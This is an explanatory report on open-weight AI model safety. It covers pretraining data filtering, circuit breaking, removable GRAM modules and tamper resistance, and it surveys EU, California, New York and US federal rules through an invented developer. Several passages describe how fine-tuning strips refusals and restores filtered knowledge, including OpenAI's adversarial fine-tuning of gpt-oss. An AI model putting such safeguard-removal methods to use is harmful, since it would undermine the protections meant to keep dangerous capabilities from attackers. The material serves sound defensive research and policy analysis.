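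To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.) The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so this safeguard can survive the harmless changes that damage refusals.

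O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. One of their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data. The questions and documents they used, along with similar sets on other subjects, had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. If they are right, filtering does most to stop people without expertise and much less to stop a state laboratory that already has the material.

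A filtered model can also use information it is given. The researchers asked the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. This matters because many AI products can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the source directly, so the model may add little. But a model could save that person time by finding and combining many sources. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a filtered model may be worse at searching too. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

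Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. It has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also make the model less useful for finding and repairing security flaws, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

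Results from a larger model were less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it reused an existing filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This suggests that a developer can't assume a filter has worked without testing the finished model. It doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it.

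### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model, since starting again would be very expensive. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect the finished model. One leading method, circuit breaking, records the model's internal activity as it processes a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. Further training then keeps the activity on harmless texts the same while pushing the activity on harmful texts as far as possible from its original pattern, so that the model can no longer use them. A stronger variant adds a simulated attacker, which searches for disturbances to the model's internal activity that bring back the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to withstand them.

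In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed biological knowledge about as well as filtering did before any tampering. It quickly stopped working once they fine-tuned the model, even on Wikipedia text. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers of these methods often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers test similar methods, the best last only several hundred training steps. Some methods last longer, but they tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

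The two sets of results probably differ because a safeguard's inventors train the model against the few kinds of attack they have thought of, and an outsider can try a different one. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety, but they also raise the possibility that no method applied after training can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough. Even a model that resists thousands of training steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

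Circuit breaking can still add to filtering, because it stopped models from answering the biology questions even when they were given the answer, which filtering alone could not do. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and supplied the relevant text, every combination of defences failed. They also tried training models on false biology, in the hope that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

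### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model, including a vaccine laboratory with good reason to want the missing knowledge. Few developers could afford to train a separate model for each kind of customer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, which cited it in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models as a possible way to make them safer.

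GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to each layer of the model before training starts. Each module is for one sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on a virology text, the general part and the virology module both contribute to its predictions, but the text mainly changes the module. In the main experiment, the general part learned from only about half of the sensitive text. While the model trains on ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the general part learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge. A model with four modules can be used with any of 16 combinations of them.

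Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 1 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Their first experiment used children's stories on different topics. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. These scores are well above zero because much of what a model needs to predict a story is general knowledge of language.

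The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, for a fifth of the training compute. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the unwanted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A filter lets through any dangerous text it doesn't recognise, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, much of what the model learns from such text still seems to collect in the right module. Since no developer can label billions of documents perfectly, this may be the method's main advantage.

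Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a method meant to erase knowledge after training mostly failed to resist. But their attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe the attack as a model of a limited adversary and expect someone with more data to recover part of the knowledge.

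They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, larger models lost more of the deleted subject and were harder to retrain. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note in their plain-language account that a larger model with a subject removed is still better at that subject than a smaller model treated the same way. This absolute level of ability is what matters to an attacker. The researchers also measured only how well the models predict text, which may not reflect how well they could help with a real task. They don't know what happens when a developer later trains such a model to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

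The developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because users could switch on any module they received. The developer could keep the complete model for approved customers. This would combine open weights with structured access, but it would work only as long as nobody leaked the complete model.

Developers could also withhold part of a model by running some of its layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. Another option is to publish encrypted weights that users must go through the developer to run, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Users couldn't run the full model independently under either arrangement, so neither is an open release, though either could be a step toward one.

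### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

None of these methods lets a developer assume that a model's safeguards will last, so OpenAI tried to find out what gpt-oss could do if someone removed them. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether attackers could fine-tune the larger version to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

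Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained private versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below "High", and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

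| Area | Compared with o3 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally ahead of the other open models, often by little; still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | Roughly 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | No success on simulated networks without hints |

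The study shows why testing only the published version can mislead. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score. A regulator who saw only the first result would learn that the model refused the questions, but not whether it could answer them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues describe the marginal risk as small but their measurements as noisy. Their training data was limited, and better software around the model might have produced stronger results. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models similarly, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. GLM-5.3's success in Irregular's simulated attacks a year later suggests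 that the cybersecurity result quickly became outdated, although those tests differed from OpenAI's.

Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a moving target, used its own framework and faced no external oversight. The target does move in the comparison with other open models, since each release raises the level the next one has to exceed. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and urge developers to consider absolute risk too. The "High" threshold is more stable, but OpenAI wrote it, and its own advisers decided whether the model had reached it. SecureBio helped run tests but had no say over the release. A careful company can reach a sound decision this way, but outsiders can do little to check it, and nothing obliges a less careful company to follow the same process.

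Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Other developers may test privately. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protection.

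An outside standard would need an agreed test of tamper resistance, and none exists yet. Results depend on the attacker's data, settings and method, so a model that withstands one attack may fail against another. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure resistance in training steps, computing power, money or effort. Casper and colleagues found that the available testing tools covered only some of the possible attacks. TamperBench is meant to make results comparable, but even with a common tool, people would still have to agree on how much resistance is enough.

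### Safeguards outside the model

In 2026 the French developer Mistral released a content filter called Shieldstral, a separate program that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, as The Next Web reports. Because its weights are open, a school or company can run it alongside an open model and choose its own rules. This protects the school's pupils or the company's customers, but an attacker can leave the filter out.

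The platforms that host models have more influence over what most people can find. They can remove versions altered for harmful use, such as the modified image models that have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to identify such models reliably among the huge number they host. Testing each one for hidden abilities would be expensive. Tools that work out a model's ancestry from its weights could help platforms and researchers trace altered copies. Developers can also build identifying marks into the weights, though the marks have to be hard to remove and hard to notice.

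Platforms must also decide what to allow. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits code that people could use to develop malware. It said such code has educational value and helps defenders. A stricter rule would also remove tools that security researchers use to find weaknesses in AI models.

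Society can also make attacks harder at stages that require more than a model. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and nuclear facilities. They also want specialist bodies to share information with the institutes that test AI. One such body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, already has a scientific board that studies how new technologies affect its treaties. DNA screening applies whether someone uses an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and changing a model's weights doesn't disable it.

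These defences take time and money, and AI developers don't control most of them. Biology is the hardest case because its defences take longest to prepare. Anthropic's July statement calls for testing to determine whether open models raise the risk. A developer might delay a release because of the results, but couldn't learn from them how long laboratories and hospitals will need to prepare.

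## Which safety requirements can the developer of an open model meet?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still meet many safety requirements. Whether it can meet a particular one depends on when the duty applies and which copies of the model it covers. Tarn, an invented company based in California, has yearly revenue of $600 million and has spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, and lawmakers often use the total as a rough sign of how capable a model may be. The model is very good at finding flaws in software. Next month Tarn plans to publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.

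### What Tarn can do before release

Tarn can test its model as thoroughly as a closed developer can, but it has to act on the results before it publishes. A closed developer who finds a problem after launch can still change a filter or suspend the service. Tarn also has more to test, because its users will be able to alter the model. It would need to remove the refusals itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out what the model can do without them. Tarn could comply with a rule to test against an attacker with a stated budget, skill and supply of data, but not with a rule to prove that no altered copy will ever be dangerous, because no test can cover every later change.

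Publishing a safety plan should be easy for Tarn, since open developers have often disclosed more than closed ones. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that major open developers scored 20 percentage points higher, on average, on a 2023 transparency index. Unlike a closed developer, Tarn can't promise to suspend misusers, so its plan has to state which test results would make it delay the release or keep the weights private. Developers that publish weights aren't always this open about safety. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

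An outside audit goes further than a plan, because independent experts check whether the company's claims are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need secure access to private information and should examine the whole company, including its information security and its use of unreleased models. Their proposal covers systems up to a year behind the best, which includes the leading open models. Tarn could give an auditor all this access before release.

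In one respect, Tarn's model would then be easier to audit than a closed one, because the published file stays the same and any outsider can examine it without asking permission. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about a closed service can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model and the software around it. The difficulty with Tarn's model is that people can alter their copies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as void when an assumption fails. Tarn's auditor might assume that removing a safeguard costs at least $100,000. If somebody later did it for $100, the auditor could withdraw the finding, but Tarn would have no way to recall the model.

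### What happens after release

Tarn can report any incident it learns about, so it can meet a deadline that starts when it discovers one. But it will learn about fewer incidents than a closed developer, which has records of what users asked for. Tarn would have to rely on security researchers, the police and the news. An authority that wants to know about more incidents also has to accept reports from hosting companies, victims and the public.

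It is harder to mark outputs so that people can recognise text or pictures as machine-made. Tarn can train its model to leave a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. But Bommasani and colleagues explain that the watermarks available for language models in 2023 did not survive fine-tuning, and worked only if users followed certain steps. A company that runs an app on Tarn's model can mark what the app produces, so this duty suits the company better than Tarn. Forgers will leave the mark out. Bommasani and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of trustworthy material instead, because only honest people need to take part. For example, a news agency could certify its own photographs.

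Monitoring also passes to whoever runs the model. Tarn can monitor customers of its own hosted service, if it has one, and other hosts can monitor theirs, but nobody monitors a person who runs the model at home.

If the model proves dangerous, Tarn can close its own service, take down the official download and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it can't delete the copies people already have. A law that requires a developer to be able to end all use of a model therefore forbids open release, whether or not its drafters intended that.

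The effect of liability depends on what a victim has to prove. One possible rule makes Tarn pay for any harm that anyone does with any copy, however altered. Tarn could never limit or end this liability, and few companies would publish a capable model on such terms. Supporters of the rule can answer that victims deserve compensation, and that a developer who can't pay for the harm from a release shouldn't make it. But a developer who gives a model away collects little of the benefit, so if it has to pay for all of the harm, it will hold back even models that do far more good than damage. Another possible rule makes Tarn pay only if it failed to take reasonable care before release. Tarn can comply with this rule, which also gives it a reason to test properly.

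The table sorts the duties for Tarn and shows how their wording can change the result.

| Duty | Result for Tarn | What the wording can change |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Can meet | Impossible if the plan must promise monitoring or withdrawal |
| Incident reports | Can meet | Impossible if Tarn must detect every incident itself |
| Testing | Can meet only before release | Impossible if Tarn must prove every later copy safe |
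| Outside audit | Can meet mainly before release | Impossible if the auditor must follow every copy |
| Marking of outputs | Passes to deployers | Impossible if the marks must survive any modification |
| Monitoring of users | Passes to hosts and deployers | Impossible if Tarn must watch every user |
| Recall or shutdown | Amounts to a ban | Possible if it covers only copies that Tarn controls |
| Liability for modified copies | Amounts to a ban if Tarn pays for all harm | Possible if Tarn pays only for carelessness before release |

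### How a neutral rule can burden open developers more

The rules in the table can affect developers of open models without mentioning those models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *Science* that most proposals and regulations do not name open models but may still affect open and closed developers unequally.

The brief points to a federal law proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, under which developers might be liable for harm done with their models. A closed developer can accept such a law because it controls how customers use its product. Some closed developers were already confident enough to promise customers legal protection against copyright claims. An open developer could be liable for harm done by people whose use of the model it can't control. It is also likely to have less money for lawyers, since the richest AI companies are mostly closed.

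Copyright law creates a similar imbalance. A developer that publishes its training data shows potential plaintiffs what it used. Artists sued Stability AI over a public dataset that allegedly contained their work. A company that had trained on the same pictures in secret would have been safer from a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues call this a perverse incentive and suggest that requiring developers to disclose training data could sometimes help. A rule that applied to all developers would remove the advantage of secrecy.

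Rules based on computing power can also miss harmful models. Open image models had caused some of the best-documented harm, but training one takes far less computing power than training a leading language model. A licensing system for the models that take the most computing power to train would burden companies like Tarn without covering the image models.

A rule that burdens open developers more than closed ones may still be justified if an open release adds more risk. The brief accepts that open image models presented unique risks, and it dates from a time when open models were much weaker at hacking than they are now. Its advice to consult open developers before passing a rule is still sound, because a small change in wording can determine whether they can comply.

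### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, names open-source models and gives them some relief. Article 53 sets four duties for the developer of any general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training material

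An open-source developer is exempt from the first two. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute the model. A licence with Llama 2's restrictions would probably not qualify. The Act's exemption doesn't require releasing the training code, so it is closer to a rule for open-weight models with permissive licences than to the Open Source Initiative's definition.

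The exemption gives open developers modest relief, since they publish much of the exempted information anyway. Both open and closed developers must still provide a summary of their training material, which partly achieves the equal disclosure that Bommasani and colleagues suggested.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, although a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Training Tarn's model took 20 times that amount. Tarn therefore loses the exemption and takes on further duties under Article 55, which have applied to new models since August 2025. It has to evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.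 Tarn can do most of this before release, but protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that open developers can hardly monitor misuse after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling users about the risks. Mistral, which publishes many of its models, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

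Article 50 of the Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, sound or pictures to mark them as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty applies to the finished system, so it would usually fall on a company that builds an app with Tarn's weights. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Tarn could take down its download page in response, but copies elsewhere would keep running. This makes the power nearly useless for a model like Tarn's, yet the Act doesn't forbid Tarn to publish it, so the Commission's influence over such a model depends mostly on the duties that apply before release.

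### California's two bills

California legislators first tried a stricter approach, SB 1047, which they passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that Meta and IBM founded, claimed in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers would need a control able to halt "the model and all derivative models". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that people wouldn't build on open models that a shutdown could disable, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research organisation.

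The final text doesn't support that reading. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, defines a full shutdown as stopping the training and any copies "controlled by a developer". The Carnegie Endowment reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, limited key requirements this way in response to the open-source community. Tarn would not have needed the ability to shut down copies of its model that others had downloaded.

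The clauses on derivatives were a more serious problem for open developers. A "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of the model and a copy combined with other software, whether or not the developer controlled it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Tarn would have had to consider what strangers might do with copies beyond its control before it published the model.

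The bill's treatment of fine-tuned copies was confusing. It counted a copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove refusals. Tarn would still have had to examine the risk of such fine-tuning, because its tests had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded both the $10 million and the computing limit would have become a developer with duties of their own.

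Developers also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to that model. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* called this inconsistent with open release and compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison leaves out that the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible", which might be very little for an open developer. Still, a company planning a release would have had to guess how a court would interpret the phrase.

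SB 1047 would therefore not have banned open models, but it might have stopped the release of the most capable ones. If testers found that Tarn's model could disable a power grid once someone had removed its refusals, Tarn could not lawfully have published the model without reducing that risk to a reasonable level. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether such a model should be published, and Wiener's supporters would say it should not.

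The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer who used enough of it to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. This made hosts responsible for monitoring and shutdown, which they can carry out. But altering or running a published model takes much less computing power than training one, so most people misusing Tarn's model would have stayed below the limit.

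A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law that drew on an expert group's work. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. The table compares it with the vetoed bill.

| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| May the developer release a risky model? | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable, including through derivatives | Yes, but it must publish a report on the model |
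| Must it be able to shut the model down? | Yes, for training and for copies it controls | No |
| Must it hire an outside auditor? | Yes, every year from 2026 | No, but a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| How soon must it report an incident? | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What is the penalty? | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute if a violation does or threatens serious harm, 30% for a repeat, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

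For Tarn, the maximum penalty for a harmful first violation falls from $20 million, before any damages, to $1 million.

California's *SB 53* (2025), as signed, fits open release quite well. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for copying and modification, so publishing Tarn's weights clearly counts. Because Tarn used more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so its own promises become binding. If Tarn carelessly promises to monitor all users, the Attorney General can penalise it for failing to. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, but only "unreleased" ones, so Tarn does not have to guard weights it has already published.

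Incident reporting is harder to apply to open models. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but Tarn's licence authorises everyone to modify them, so this category doesn't apply. Tarn would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, whoever was running the copy. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so Tarn wouldn't have to report that a criminal had used its model to break into one small hospital. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Members of the public can also report incidents.

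SB 53 also settles part of the argument about baselines. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". When Tarn assesses the added danger of its model's answers, it may therefore compare them with a textbook, but not with a rival model's answers. This prevents developers from justifying each release by the one before it. The exception covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to a model that carries out an attack itself.

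The law's weak point is its revenue limit. If Tarn earned $400 million, it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. The same weights would be just as dangerous in an attacker's hands. The legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will consult the open-source community and others each year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

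### New York's RAISE Act

New York arrived at similar rules after amending its original law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she signed substantial amendments on 27 March 2026. Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

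New York's original RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also identify large developers by revenue rather than computing power. A start-up with wealthy investors can train and publish a very capable open model while earning almost nothing, so under the final version it would escape the heaviest duties, which include publishing and following a safety framework.

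The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Anyone in the state can download and run Tarn's model, so Tarn could hardly avoid the law by staying out of New York. Complying should take little beyond what California already requires. But the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make further rules, and could add some that open developers find harder to meet.

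### The federal advice of 2024 and what followed

The federal government looked at open models before either state acted. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on them, and it published its advice on 30 July 2024. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, its central recommendation was that the government should collect more evidence before regulating open models. Waiting was reasonable because researchers had few good measurements of the risk that a release added at the time. But waiting depended on somebody monitoring the models and on the government being ready to act on the results.

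California's legislature passed SB 1047 a month later. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and that July *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models, only voluntary guidelines. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Federal policy had moved from studying whether to restrict open models to opposing many of the states' rules. California and New York kept their laws, though California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2026 the White House introduced a framework for testing models.

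### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

All these laws let the developer decide whether to publish, except that SB 1047 would have forbidden unreasonable risks. *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025, published as a paper in February 2026) proposes basing that decision on evidence. Most models would stay freely downloadable, including those already published. If a new model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights to vetted researchers, much as medical databases share patients' genetic data. It could also let researchers use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would have to keep the model private.

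Vetted downloads are the weakest of these tiers because one leaked copy can give everyone access to the model, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids this problem and still lets scientists do much of their work.

Under the proposal, government safety institutes would do most of the work of judging models. They would set the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and perhaps with classified information from security agencies. They could follow the British institute's "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a defined standard. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. But the institutes have different priorities. *Beyond the Binary* described Singapore's as more concerned with particular applications, and the future of the American one as uncertain. The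 proposal also leaves open who decides when a developer and an institute disagree. Unless a law gives someone the power to decide, a developer could ignore an unfavourable verdict.

The proposal also doesn't set a threshold. It illustrates the need for one with a comparison from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry high risks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index. The comparison shows that companies apply different standards, but a general index doesn't measure how useful R1 would be to someone making a weapon. A usable threshold would have to name a dangerous task, the attacker's resources, and the baseline for comparison. If the baseline moved as new models came out, small risks would add up. A fixed baseline would eventually catch almost every new model, including some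 that defenders have already prepared for.

A threshold that delays release could avoid part of this difficulty. Tarn might first give its model to software companies for six months, so they could fix the flaws it finds, and then publish the weights after another test. The delay would have to be much longer for biology, where defenders need years, and nobody can say in advance when it should end.

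The proposal offers no effective way to deal with a developer abroad who ignores the tiers. The hope is that the safety institutes will agree on common standards, but the proposal reports that the United States and Britain did not sign even the general declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Suppose Tarn holds back its model and a foreign company publishes an equally capable one three months later. The restriction has given defenders three extra months, and Tarn has lost users to its rival. Governments could order hosting sites in their jurisdiction to remove the foreign model, or forbid public bodies to use it, but attackers would download it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act does apply to foreign developers who offer models in Europe, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no money or business there.

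A country's system of tiers therefore gains the most time when the country's developers are well ahead of everyone else who publishes weights. A system that bound only American and European developers would not have applied to the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

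## Where did the sides stand in the 2026 dispute over open weights?

By 2026 the strongest open models came from China, and American officials had three separate reasons to worry about them: their origin, their openness and their growing hacking capability. Politicians and companies often argued about all three at once, although a measure aimed at one may not address the others. If the government barred American companies from using a Chinese model, criminals could still download it.

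### From the June order to the July letter

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI models on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June was narrower.

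Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

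The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Its tests cover hacking but not biology. It gives officials no new power to stop a release and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer could take part in the review, learn that its model is dangerous and publish the weights anyway.

In July, reports suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 250 companies and other organisations. Many signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, publish, host or build on open models. OpenAI and Google signed too, although they offer their best models only as services. So did Mozilla, which had made a similar case in its 2023 joint statement, and EleutherAI, whose researchers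 had helped develop the filtering of dangerous training data.

The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or factory use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when necessary. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions", and they do not mention China by name.

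Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July after some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so whether Chinese companies publish their weights hardly affects this risk. His second concern was misuse of open models by criminals or terrorists.

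### The White House framework

The White House completed its framework in August but did not publish it. Officials presented it to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on such meetings. Those people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excluded open models and included a statement that nothing in the framework should restrict them after release.

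During the review period, a developer would keep its model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. The review is voluntary, but Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives thought skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework.

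On these terms, the invented company Tarn could publish its flaw-finding model without federal review, but a competitor with an equally capable closed model would be expected to submit it. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, since the competitor can still repair or withdraw its model after release and Tarn can't. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because American open models compete with cheap Chinese ones and a review could slow the American models down.

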